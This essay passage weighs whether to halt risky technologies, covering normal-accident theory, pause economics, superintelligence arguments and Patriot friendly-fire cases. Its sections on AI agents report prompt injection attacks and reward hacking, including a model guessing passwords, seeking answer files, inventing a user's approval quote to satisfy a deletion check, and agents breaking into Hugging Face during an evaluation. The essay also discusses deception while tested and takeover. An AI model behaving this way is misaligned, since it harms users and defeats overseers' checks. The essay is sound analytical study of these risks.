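The political scientist Scott Sagan tested the two theories on accidents and near misses involving American nuclear weapons, and found that Perrow's explained them better. The organisations that handled the weapons often failed to learn from accidents because each was protecting its own interests. Leveson and colleagues reply that the same near misses could be evidence of either luck or good defences. No nuclear weapon has detonated by accident, but this supports La Porte and Roberts only weakly. By the rule of three, 60 years without such an accident show only that the rate is probably below one in 20 years.

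A record like that can't refute Perrow either, because he allowed that a normal accident might be very rare. Sagan's evidence about learning is more useful for choosing between a ban and a repair. If an organisation hides its near misses, nobody will repair what caused them, whether or not the system is too complex in principle.

### The engineers' objection

Leveson and colleagues, who approach safety as systems engineers, accept that complexity and coupling make accidents more likely but reject Perrow's ranking of whole industries. Airliners have very few accidents despite being in his most dangerous quadrant, while mining ranks low and has killed many people. This comparison is slightly unfair to Perrow, because he attributed most mining accidents to single failures and claimed only that *system* accidents were inevitable in the dangerous quadrant.

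A stronger objection is that he defined his two properties vaguely. In a footnote that Leveson and colleagues quote, he admits that he may have judged an industry's complexity partly by how often it had system accidents. If so, his ranking of industries by complexity can't also be evidence that complexity causes those accidents.

They also object that Perrow treated coupling as a fixed feature of an industry, although engineers usually choose it. Air traffic controllers keep aircraft far apart so that there is time to correct a mistake, and they divide the sky into sectors that have little effect on each other. American nuclear plants resembled one another because the country had in effect mandated one basic design. Other countries built different reactors, and Perrow mentions reports that Canada's were more forgiving, though less efficient. The objection also applies to La Porte and Roberts,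 since some of the safest organisations they studied ran systems that engineers had deliberately made loosely coupled.

The practical question is then whether engineers can loosen a particular design, and how much performance its owners would lose. For example, a company could let its delivery robots stop and wait whenever they lose contact with the server, but meals would sometimes arrive late and cold.

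### Are AI agents such systems?

AI agents fit Perrow's description of complexity well. Their developers only partly understand how they work and have to infer what went wrong from indirect evidence. Thousands of agents may also run on the same model and share its weaknesses, just as Uber's test cars shared the weaknesses of their software. In a July 2026 notice, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) warned of "cascading failures across interconnected systems" and of interactions between agents that are hard to oversee.

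How tightly agents are coupled to other systems depends more on how people use them. An office assistant that prepares refunds for a clerk to approve in the evening is loosely coupled to the company's bank account. If the assistant pays the refunds immediately and a second agent uses its figures to reorder stock, an error can spread before the clerk sees it. In joint guidance quoted by ASIS International, national cyber agencies in effect recommend looser coupling, advising organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and to put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency.

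Two of the most persistent faults in AI agents can occur without a complicated chain of failures, though. Developers have repaired both repeatedly, but they have come back.

### Hostile text that an agent obeys

In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in text that an AI system will read, and the system follows them as if they came from its user. An assistant summarising an inbox might obey a stranger's email and forward private messages. The attacker intends the harm, so this is not strictly an accident, but no developer wanted the weakness. Attackers also make repair harder, because a fault that ordinary use would reveal once in a billion emails hardly matters until someone looks for it.

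David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, thinks prompt injection may never be fully prevented. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), he compares it with SQL injection, in which an attacker enters database commands on a web page and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with "parameterised queries", which keep whatever a visitor types separate from the commands. A language model has no such separation, because it receives instructions and data as one stream of text and predicts what comes next. Developers can train it to give their instructions priority, which makes it less likely to follow instructions in the data, but it still might.

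Developers have reached much the same view. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an AI attacker that the company trained to find weaknesses in its browser agent. The attacker found strategies that human testers and outside reports had missed, and OpenAI retrained the agent to resist them. The company still expects that prompt injection will never be fully "solved", and likens it to online scams. ASD's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from six national agencies, treats the fault as inherited from the language models inside agents.

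Repairs have nevertheless made a large difference. In August 2025, Willison (2025) reported that 23.6 per cent of Anthropic's 123 test attacks had succeeded against its browser agent before the company added protections. By July 2026, according to The Decoder, no attacks succeeded against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. The improvement is hard to dismiss, although the tests were different and, by the rule of three, no successes in 129 scenarios are consistent with a true rate of up to 2.3 per cent.

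The table gives the chance that an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts on a public benchmark run by the security firm Gray Swan, before and after the attacks changed. The July figures come from The Decoder and the September ones from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1.

| Model | July 2026 | September 2026, with newer attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2.8% | 6.5% |
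| Claude Fable 5.1 | Not yet released | 1.0% |

The rates for the two older models more than doubled in about six weeks. Gray Swan had added 670 attacks and nine scenarios to the data that Anthropic reported. The test conditions changed too, so newer attacks may not explain the whole rise. Fable 5.1 then did much better than either model, but it faced attacks that people had developed against other models. Anthropic acknowledges that models usually do worse against attacks tailored to them.

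Repeated attempts also help an attacker. VentureBeat reported figures that Anthropic published in February 2026 for attacks on an agent that operates a computer through its screen. Without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6 per cent without safeguards and 57.1 per cent with them.

Retraining a model on known attacks may not protect it against new ones. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers attacked a small model with two automated tools, then retrained one version of the model on each tool's successful attacks. One tool supplied 7,132 attacks and the other 4,282. When tested on attacks it had not seen before, the version trained on the larger collection was hijacked in up to 19 of 40 tasks, compared with 11 for the other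 version. A gap of eight tasks could be due to chance, but the same pattern appeared in three of the researchers' four set-ups. They suspect that the larger collection consisted mostly of a few tricks in thousands of different wordings.

The researchers then rewarded the attack tool for finding new techniques, and trained the agent to check whether each action served the user's request. Standard attacks now worked less than 0.5 per cent of the time, but attackers who kept rewriting their text for about 250 attempts still succeeded in up to 10 per cent of the 40 tasks. The researchers had chosen tasks that were known weak spots, so the rate in ordinary use would presumably be lower.

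### Meeting the target and defeating its purpose

A system trained towards a measured goal may find a way to score well that defeats the goal's purpose. Researchers call this reward hacking. If a company trains a delivery robot to avoid triggering its front bumper, the robot may learn to brush past people with its side. Nobody has attacked the robot, and nothing in it has malfunctioned. Wiener's war machine, which might sacrifice the nation for a winning score, had the same fault.

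Anthropic found an example while training Claude Mythos 5.1, which is the same model as Fable 5.1 but with fewer restrictions. A small fraction of the practice tasks opened on a login screen but supplied no password, so training rewarded the model for guessing one. In later tests, which used software that did not have this flaw during training, every Claude model Anthropic tried guessed at passwords in every task. Mythos 5.1 also took other shortcuts, such as searching for a file with the answers, in about 15 per cent of a new set of tasks.

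When Anthropic checked all its practice environments for computer use, it found that about half rewarded such shortcuts or left room for them. It had tested new environments before using them, but with older models that were not capable enough to find some of the shortcuts. A repair can therefore stop working even if nobody changes it, because a newer model may find a way round a rule that held for an older one.

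The company removed those environments from future training and added tasks that discourage shortcuts. It had some reason to expect this to help, since Mythos 5.1 successfully cheated during training at or near the lowest rate of any recent Claude model. But the habit persisted in everyday work. In one case, an agent needed a user's explicit approval before deleting something, and it satisfied the wording of the check by supplying a quotation that the user had never written.

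Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 got round restrictions in fewer than 0.01 per cent of the completions it monitored, usually to finish the user's task. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, published six weeks earlier, had reported similar behaviour, also at a rate below 0.01 per cent. With a million completions a day, such a rate could still mean nearly 100 cases daily.

### Signs of a class-wide fault

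A fault that keeps returning in new forms after repairs may be class-wide. Prompt injection and reward hacking have both done this. But so did SQL injection, which was first described in the 1990s and peaked around 2010. Attacks continued because few websites had adopted a proper defence, and they became rare once better defaults spread. Recurrence is stronger evidence of a class-wide fault if engineers have looked for a way to repair the underlying cause and can explain why there isn't one. David C offers such an explanation for today's language models, though that explanation does not rule out a future model that keeps instructions and data apart.

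It is also a bad sign if products from independent developers have the same fault. Fortune (2025) reported that researchers had manipulated OpenAI's Atlas browser soon after its launch, and that Brave, a rival browser company, had disclosed a flaw in Perplexity's Comet and warned that all AI browsers were vulnerable. Reward hacking has also occurred at OpenAI as well as Anthropic. The evaluator METR found that OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 seemed mainly to be trying to learn how their evaluation was scored. But separate companies can have the same fault because they share a design. Many utilities ran American reactors, and a weakness common to all the reactors might have come from their one basic design rather than from nuclear power itself. AI companies likewise build their agents on much the same kind of language model.

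Even a fault shared by a whole class may be much more severe in some systems than in others, and a ban on the class would treat them all alike. On the September benchmark, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 1.0 per cent of the time against Fable 5.1 and between 24 and 53 per cent against most other developers' models.

A fault is hardest to remove when it follows from the feature that makes the system useful. OpenAI observes that a browser agent is useful because it can read almost anything and do almost anything its user can, and that these same abilities make an attack dangerous. Reward hacking has a similar origin, since people want AI systems to find solutions that nobody has thought of. Air travel is useful because many aircraft can share the sky, which is also why they can collide, but separation rules and narrow routes greatly reduced that danger while keeping air travel useful.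 Some protections for AI agents also do little to reduce their usefulness. In the experiment that Help Net Security describes, the better-trained agent completed 65 per cent of ordinary tasks, compared with 62 per cent for the original.

Prompt injection shows all three signs, so it is probably class-wide. Developers may never eliminate it, but they can limit its effects. David C recommends a proposal to reduce an agent's powers, whenever it reads someone's text, to those of the person who wrote it. An assistant reading a stranger's email could then summarise it but not make a payment. However, The Record notes that the proposal's author expected it to "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents". If the remaining risk is still too great, David C suggests that the task may not suit a language model. Ruling out the task would prohibit one use of the technology without banning it entirely.

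The DuPont family's early gunpowder mills in Delaware followed the same principle. Each had thick stone walls on three sides and a thin wooden one facing the river, so an explosion threw the debris into the water and spared the mill next door. This meant the builders didn't need to prevent every explosion. Limiting an agent's powers should work in much the same way against prompt injection, but it is less reliable against reward hacking, because the agent itself may look for a way around the limits.

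## Harms too large to learn from, and the cost of stopping

The DuPonts could rebuild a mill with thicker walls after an explosion, but some failures would leave nobody to make repairs. When a failure could be that bad, people may have good reason to stop even if engineers can probably remove the fault.

Suppose engineers are 99 per cent sure that a repair will hold. If the fault could kill a million people, the remaining 1 per cent means an expected loss of 10,000 lives.

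Whether a harm can be reversed matters as well as its size. Economies recover from severe recessions. A pedestrian's death is irreversible, but the city survives it and can change its robots. A loss that is both enormous and irreversible ends the learning that the case for repair depends on. Such a risk becomes more dangerous when it is repeated. A company can live indefinitely with a 1 per cent chance each year of losing ten robots, because its earnings in good years cover the loss. But a country with a 1 per cent chance of destruction each year has only a 37 per cent chance of lasting a century.

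### Precaution and its own risks

Under the precautionary principle, people should act against a serious danger before anyone has proved that it exists. The strong form puts the burden of proof on whoever creates a potential risk, and it calls for regulation even if nobody can show that significant harm is likely. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein rejects this form as "literally paralyzing" because every option, including doing nothing, carries some risk, and the principle therefore forbids them all. The council could not allow robots, because they may hit pedestrians, or ban them, because a ban may put more mopeds on the road.

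The philosopher Neil Manson made a related objection in 2002. If the mere possibility of a catastrophe justified preventing it, the same reasoning would count against the precaution, because one can always imagine the precaution causing a catastrophe. A ban on delivery robots, for example, could conceivably drive away the engineer who would have stopped the next pandemic.

Stephen Gardiner, another philosopher, answered such objections in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006) by narrowing the principle. He recommended choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, but only under these conditions, most of which he took from John Rawls:

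1. People cannot estimate how likely the outcomes are, or have good reason to distrust the estimates.
2. They care little about anything they might gain beyond what the cautious option guarantees.
3. The other options could have outcomes that they cannot accept.
4. The threats are realistic and not merely imaginable.

Wiener's nuclear launch machine meets these conditions well. Nobody could estimate how often it would go wrong, it would gain a country only a few minutes, and at worst it would destroy the country. Delivery robots do not meet them, because the risk can be estimated from other cities' injury records, and cities already accept harms as serious as a broken hip from cars. Superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than humanity, is harder to classify. Someone who expects it to cure most diseases cares a great deal about the gains, so for that person Gardiner's principle does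 not require stopping.

Sunstein's objection is weaker against this version, but it still applies. The cautious option must itself be tolerable, so a government still has to ask what would happen after a ban.

Other philosophers doubt that Gardiner found the right conditions. *There is no core to precaution* argues that no single rule can capture what careful people do, and uses the varied safety practices of navigation as its example. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) defends precaution by appealing to risk-avoidance, which means giving worse outcomes extra weight even when people know exactly how likely those outcomes are. This seems right, because a council that learned the chance of a disaster was exactly 1 in 10,000 would have little reason to worry less about its size.

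### What a pause can teach

A halt can also be worthwhile because of what people learn during it. In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, explained why this matters for irreversible decisions. A government that waits a year can still build a dam, but it cannot recover a valley it has flooded. Quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment, exists only if there is something to learn.

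A small model shows how much a pause has to teach. A technology brings a benefit *B* in each of *n* periods, but there is a probability *p* that it is dangerous and will cause an irreversible loss *L*. The council can start now or pause for one period, and a pause has a probability *q* of revealing the truth. Starting now is worth, on average,

nB − pL

A pause costs one period's benefit, *B*. With probability *qp*, it reveals a real danger in time. The council then avoids the loss but gives up the benefits of the remaining *n* − 1 periods. If going ahead would still be worthwhile without new information, the pause therefore pays when

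qp(L − (n − 1)B) > B

Suppose *n* is 10, *p* is 0.01 and *L* is 500*B*. Starting now is worth 10*B* − 5*B* = 5*B*, so a simple comparison of costs and benefits favours starting. But pausing is worth more if *q*, the chance of learning the truth, is above about 0.20. If *q* is 0.5, pausing is worth about 6.5*B*.

If nobody investigates anything during a pause, *q* is zero and the pause only postpones the same gamble. Longer pauses also need a much higher *q* to be worthwhile. With these numbers, a four-period pause is worthwhile only if it has at least an 81 per cent chance of revealing the truth, and a five-period pause would not be worthwhile even if it were certain to reveal it.

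The result also depends heavily on *p*. In the table, the other numbers stay the same, and a one-period pause has a 50% chance of revealing the truth.

| Probability that the technology is dangerous | Value of starting now | Value of pausing first | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.5*B* | 8.7*B* | Start |
| 1% | 5*B* | 6.5*B* | Pause |
| 10% | −40*B* | 4.1*B* | Pause, then start only if the technology proves safe |

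A permanent ban is worth zero in every row. Even at 10 per cent, the pause is better than a ban because the technology may turn out to be safe.

People who agree about the danger can still disagree about how long a pause must last to be useful. In March 2023, an open letter asked AI companies to stop training their most powerful systems for six months. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the dangers of AI, replied in *Time* magazine that this was far too short. *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* suggested that making superhuman AI safe could take at least 30 years, half as long as AI research had already lasted. In the model's terms, he thought that a six-month pause had a *q* close to zero.

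### When people learn only from use

Arrow and Fisher assumed that information would arrive with time, whether or not anyone developed the valley. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, calls this "independent learning". Engineers often learn about machines by running them, and if that were the only way to learn, a pause would have a *q* of zero.

A limited trial can help. If the council allows a tenth of the planned robots for one period, it gives up 0.9*B* instead of *B*, so the trial is worthwhile if *q* is above 0.18. The council will probably also learn more than it would by allowing no robots. But the calculation assumes that the trial cannot cause the loss. Thirty robots should break about a tenth as many hips as 300, whereas a bacterium that spreads by itself might cause the whole loss from one field.

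In RAND's *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves compared releasing self-driving cars once they were 10 per cent safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75 or 90 per cent safer. Their model covered 500 scenarios of how the cars might spread and improve, according to RAND's *Estimating the Cost of Waiting for Nearly Perfect Automated Vehicles*. In the long term, waiting never led to fewer deaths. The totals were similar at best, and in some scenarios waiting led to more than half a million additional deaths.

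The benefits of releasing autonomous vehicles early build up slowly. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* reported that early release could prevent thousands of deaths over 15 years and possibly hundreds of thousands over 30. In the first 15 years, early release was better in nearly all the scenarios.

A rough calculation shows how such large numbers could arise. In a 2016 speech quoted in RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives*, Mark Rosekind, then head of America's road safety regulator, put the previous year's road deaths at 35,200. At that rate, if cars that were 10 per cent safer did all the driving, they would prevent about 35,000 deaths in a decade. If early use also helped engineers produce cars that were 90 per cent safer ten years sooner, those cars would prevent about 317,000 deaths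 in those ten years. Most of the benefit would then come from improving the cars sooner, so the case for early release depends on whether putting them on the road speeds up their improvement.

The policy would also be hard to apply, because nobody can confirm beforehand that a car is 10 per cent safer. Estimating a death rate to within about 5 per cent takes some 400 deaths, or around 40 billion miles of driving if the rate is close to that of human drivers. A regulator would have to rely on more common events, such as injuries, and hope that deaths followed the same pattern. If the cars were 10 per cent worse than human drivers, releasing them early would cause extra deaths until engineers improved them. Even so, engineers would survive to study each crash, and the regulator could reverse its decision.

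### The argument that there is only one try

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligent AI would not allow such learning. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit organisation in California, and they published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. The book's website describes the challenge, in *Resources for Chapter 10*, as getting useful work from a superintelligence reliably and without causing a catastrophe. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

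1. If development continues, someone will build an AI that could kill everyone if it turned against people.
2. Nobody can safely test an AI at that level, because a failed test could itself be fatal.
3. Its makers will therefore have to rely on methods that they developed on weaker AIs.
4. Some of those methods will fail, because the stronger AI and its situation will be different.
5. A serious enough failure will kill everyone, so nobody will be able to correct it.
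6. People understand AI too poorly to get everything important right the first time.
7. Therefore, nobody should build a superintelligence with anything like today's methods.

Yudkowsky's *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* defends several of these steps with cases from engineering and war. On testing, he points out that lending someone ten dollars does not show whether they can be trusted with a billion, because a clever thief would return the ten. Likewise, an AI that reasons well would know whether it was strong enough to win, so its good behaviour while weak would prove little.

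His example of a difference that tests miss is the Mars Observer, an $813 million space probe. NASA lost contact with it in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The best guess is that fuel vapours leaked past a valve during 11 months in space, collected in the pipes and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA understood the physics, but a test chamber on Earth could not reproduce 11 months of weightlessness.

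Yudkowsky also describes a failed repair. The Viking 1 lander could receive new software by radio, and in November 1982 NASA sent an update to protect its ageing battery. The update accidentally overwrote the program that aimed the antenna, and nobody could reach the lander again. Owners of autonomous systems face the same danger whenever a correction could break something that later corrections depend on.

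A project that can survive many small mistakes may still be unable to survive a large one. Yudkowsky makes this point in answer to critics, who often argue that people will get many tries because most AI failures are small. He notes that a country can survive losing most of the battles in a war, but France had only one chance to stop the German invasion of 1940.

This defence refutes the claim that small failures make the whole project safe, but it doesn't show how likely the large failure is. Its examples are all failures, although Viking 1 landed on Mars at NASA's first attempt and worked there for six years. Yudkowsky accepts that careful engineers sometimes succeed first time, but he thinks they do so because they start with a design that should work according to well-understood science. He compares AI developers to medieval alchemists, who had recipes but no theory. The argument therefore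 depends heavily on the premise that people understand AI too poorly, and it would weaken if researchers learned to read an AI's goals reliably from its internal workings. Since the conclusion rules out only methods like today's, it supports a very long moratorium better than a permanent prohibition.

Some critics accept part of the argument but not its certainty. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* (joshc, 2025) accepts that an AI takeover is plausible but rejects the claim that it is more than 98 per cent likely. Vladimir Nesov, commenting on the post, is convinced that a superintelligence built soon would almost certainly take over, but not that it would almost certainly kill everyone. These are good objections to the book's title but weaker objections to stopping, because a 10 per cent chance of an enormous loss was enough to justify a pause in the waiting model.

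### Gradual deployment

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, dispute the step from weaker AIs to stronger ones. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that people will not let an AI make important decisions until it has performed reliably in less important ones. They imagine telling a robot to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone gave it control of a factory.

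An AI might pass such tests by behaving well only until it had power. Narayanan and Kapoor treat this as an engineering problem. Developers can examine the inside of an AI in ways they can't examine a person, and they can use other AIs to help detect deception. Safeguards outside the AI, such as financial controls, would still apply if the tests missed something.

MIRI's critics on the forum LessWrong claim only that lessons from weak AIs may carry over well enough to stronger ones. One commenter on *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* observes that a machine built in America usually works in Australia, because the differences between the two places don't affect most machines. A commenter on *The Problem*, MIRI's summary of its case, estimates that an AI takeover would be about a third as likely if researchers had three years to work with AIs of nearly human ability before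 superintelligence arrived.

Yudkowsky would object that the move to superintelligence is a much bigger change than shipping a toaster to Sydney. A robot that steals paperclips fails visibly, but a more capable AI might not. He objects similarly to the proposal that several superintelligences could keep one another in check, because people would not get another chance to design a better arrangement if that one failed.

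Recent AI models provide evidence for both sides. When Anthropic used older models to check practice tasks, it missed shortcuts that newer models found, the kind of failure Yudkowsky expects. But the company then discovered the problem and changed the tasks, as defenders of gradual deployment would expect. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face are harder to reconcile with gradual deployment, because they did it during an evaluation, before anyone had decided to trust them with more. Gradual deployment protects people only if the system stays contained at every stage and someone is willing to hold it back when it fails.

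### Preparing for failures

Narayanan and Kapoor's main alternative to stopping is resilience, in much the sense Wildavsky used the word. They would strengthen computer security, create early warning systems, protect whistleblowers and require companies to report failures. Their *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) adds that laboratories selling synthetic DNA could screen their orders better, which would make a biological attack harder whether or not the attacker used AI. *Toward a Grand Strategy for AI Resilience* (RAND, 2026) likewise recommends resilience as the central goal of AI policy.

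Resilience doesn't require anyone to know how dangerous AI is. That is an advantage if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe have no sound basis, because there is no record of similar events and no precise model. In the waiting model, raising *p* from 0.1 to 10 per cent was enough to change the answer from "start" to "do not start without better evidence". Their objection is therefore serious for anybody who wants to use such a model to settle whether to start.

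Narayanan and Kapoor have good reasons to doubt that governments could enforce a pause, but it is less clear that their view of the danger counts against one. They call catastrophic misbehaviour by AI a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and research might show whether it is. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements settled the question. But Arrow and Fisher's argument for waiting works best for risks that research can settle, and waiting would be more valuable if researchers could learn the answer without building more powerful systems.

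In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) combine resilience with higher expectations of AI. They call advanced AI transformative, expect it to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. They still think that how quickly people and organisations change will limit AI's effects more than its abilities will. They want other defences besides training AI to behave well, and consider resilience the most neglected. They also plan regular tests of whether AI agents can do open-ended research, partly to get early warning. In the first tests, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers. Such tests would help a government decide when to slow down, if it had prepared to act on the results.

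Nobody can recover from extinction, so resilience can help only by making it less likely. For example, better computer security might stop an AI from seizing the systems it would need to cause it. That protection would be worth having, but it would do little to reassure someone who expects a superintelligence to get around it.

Governments may also fail to pay for resilience. In *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?* (2026), Narayanan and Kapoor describe a 2019 warning about pandemics that put the cost of adequate preparation at one or two dollars per person a year in most countries. At least 11 expert panels have made recommendations since the 2009 swine flu pandemic, and governments never carried out most of those recommendations. Narayanan and Kapoor cite this to show that the world needs to invest more. It is also a reason to doubt that a government that rejects a ban will spend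 the money on resilience instead.

### Enforcing a halt

Stopping a technology can do harm even when everyone obeys. The American government once restricted exports of encryption software because criminals might use it to hide their messages, and it criminally investigated a programmer who had released some. Courts and officials eventually lifted most of the limits, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping. Kapoor and Narayanan use this history as a warning against restricting AI. It shows that a restriction can block benefits that its supporters underestimate. But nobody thought that one badly written encryption program might kill everyone, so encryption and AI would fall in different places on Perrow's chart, which weighs the cost of the alternatives against the potential for catastrophe.

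Many people would not obey a ban on AI development. Governments have limited the spread of nuclear weapons partly because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to make and hard to hide. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that AI has no equivalent. The main techniques are public, and rivals can match the most capable systems within months. Inspectors could watch the largest data centres, but this would become less useful as training got cheaper. To keep control, a government might then have to license every release, forbid developers to publish their models or restrict researchers' travel. It could enforce a halt abroad by sabotaging or attacking another country's data centres, but this would risk war.

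They probably understate the importance of computer chips. Governments can inspect chips while leading research still needs as much computing power as SE Gyges described, but this may not last. *Foom & Doom 1* predicts a new kind of AI that needs very little computing power to train, and estimates that getting from an apparently unimportant version to superintelligence could take at most 30 person-years of research. A cap on computing power would miss such a project. The essay admits that its prediction is unusual, but it is a problem for supporters of a ban because the most dangerous projects would be the hardest for inspectors to detect.

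A halt that binds only some developers may also shift the work to others who take less care. To apply the moped calculation here, suppose the chance of disaster is 1 per cent if a careful developer leads and 3 per cent if a careless one does. Let *d* be the probability that the careless developer takes over if the careful one stops, and assume that otherwise nobody builds the system. The chance of disaster after stopping is then 3*d* per cent, so stopping makes people safer only if *d* is below one third.

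*AI is Not Normal Technology* rejects Narayanan and Kapoor's view that AI is merely a new tool, but agrees with some of their policies. Its reason is that, because AI is so unusual, America and its allies must not slow down their defences while their adversaries improve their attacks. A purely national ban, such as the one proposed in the US Congress in 2026, is open to this objection.

The size of *d* is uncertain, however, even though rivals are only months behind. A halt by the leader would slow them too if they are close because they copy its methods, but it would gain the world only a few months if they discovered those methods independently. Rivals' interest in safety also depends on who would suffer from a failure. Narayanan and Kapoor expect most AI accidents to do their damage locally, so a country that neglects safety mainly hurts its own people. They compare this with nuclear power,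 which never had an arms race like the one over nuclear weapons. But the risk of a superintelligence killing everyone gives every government a reason to join a halt, though each would still need a way to check that the others had stopped.

A narrower halt would give up less. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* proposes that the United States prepare to slow only the kinds of AI development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm, and move resources towards work that makes further automation safer. According to the paper, it is unclear whether even this would do more good than harm, because a government might carry it out badly. The paper still recommends preparing now, since a government that waits until it is sure may have no way to slow anything down.

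## Autonomous weapons: objections that rest on accidents and objections that do not

Whether a halt is worth its drawbacks has so far depended on how likely a failure is and how much harm it would do. But some opponents of autonomous weapons would still object to them if a failure were impossible. Once activated, these weapons select and attack targets without anyone approving the strike. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the person who launches one may not know exactly what it will hit, or when or where.

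We can sort objections to autonomous weapons by asking whether they would still apply if the weapons had a perfect safety record. Suppose a weapon hit only the people its owners meant to hit, and never anyone whom the laws of war protect. Someone who had opposed it because it might mistake a school bus for a troop carrier would no longer have a reason to. That objection is accident-based, and it weakens each time engineers make the weapon less prone to such mistakes. Someone who thinks no machine should choose whom to kill would have as much reason to object as before, so that objection is one of principle.

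An objection based on accidents shows what engineers need to repair and suggests when a ban could end, while an objection of principle does neither. In 1995, for example, countries agreed to ban laser weapons designed to blind people. The objection was to blinding people deliberately, so a more accurate laser would have been worse.

Some objections also pass the test even though they have little to do with the morality of killing by machine. Human rights groups fear that cheap autonomous weapons will reach terrorists and repressive police forces, according to WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026). In theory, someone could program a swarm of drones to kill everyone carrying a poster. Such a swarm would be working as intended, so better engineering would not address this fear, though export controls might.

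### The Patriot shootings of 2003

The Patriot is an American air-defence system with a radar, a control station and missile launchers. In semi-automatic mode an operator must approve each shot, and in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on the Patriot for more than 35 years, traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, an earlier system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Hawley points out in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that the Patriot watches lower, much more crowded airspace, where it is easier to mistake a friend for an enemy.

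Early on 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. A Patriot's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and showed it coming straight at the battery. The crew had about a minute to decide. They fired, killing both men in the aircraft. In the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), investigators found causes on both sides:

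- The computer's criteria were based on anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and were so broad that a descending Tornado met them.
- The Tornado's identification equipment, which should have answered the Patriot's signal, had probably lost power without warning the crew.
- The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted identification signal.
- Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew knew little about other traffic in the area.
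- The Army had trained the crew to react quickly and trust the system. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft.

A person approved this shot, so the Patriot was not strictly acting as an autonomous weapon. But Hawley thinks such approval can mean very little. He writes that an automated system in the hands of a badly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system".

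Commanders then had the batteries keep their launchers on standby, so that the system could stay in automatic mode without firing. On 2 April, a Patriot reported a ballistic missile that did not exist, probably because of radar interference. A battalion officer ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. He either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired. Hawley believes that the interceptor switched on its own seeker, found no missile and locked on to a nearby US Navy F-18. It killed the pilot. The standby order was a sensible correction, but it relied on an officer remembering, under pressure, that a ready launcher would fire in automatic mode.

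In between, a Patriot radar had locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot destroyed the radar with a missile. Nobody was hurt.

### What the Army changed

After the second shooting, the Air Force barred the batteries from firing without its permission, even in self-defence, and they launched no more missiles in that war. The Army later added satellite radios and better software for identifying aircraft, according to the U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom*. The head of the Royal Air Force's Strike Command, who reviewed the British inquiry, recommended changing the Tornado's equipment so that every kind of identification failure would trigger a cockpit warning. Hawley reports that Patriot crews now practise on cases like these and learn to question the computer. But he also found that their training was not much longer, that they still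 changed jobs before they became proficient, and that similar incidents still happened in tests of new software.

People had known about some of the faults before the war. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, observed that the identification system had performed badly in many exercises and said it was "puzzled" that nobody had properly fixed it. *Machine Failing* (2024) blames the Army's process for buying software, in which operators tested the system only when it was too late to change the basic design. Hawley had warned about the automatic mode in 1992. The Patriot's failures were largely repairable, but for more than a decade nobody made the Army repair them.

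Two of the Patriots' 11 engagements hit friendly aircraft, a rate of 18 per cent that the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable. But coalition aircraft made 41,000 flights, so the Patriots shot down an aircraft on about one flight in 20,000. The 18 per cent rate is so high mainly because there were few enemy missiles to shoot at. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles at the defended areas instead of nine, the same two mistakes would have been 0.2 per cent of the engagements. This is a reason to restrict the automatic mode to heavy missile attacks, when people are too slow to approve each shot anyway.

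### When identical weapons fail together

People stopped the Patriot missile systems after two mistakes, but Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, worries about weapons that nobody could stop in time. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), he argues that an autonomous weapon may fail less often than one under human control and still be more dangerous, because each failure can do more damage.

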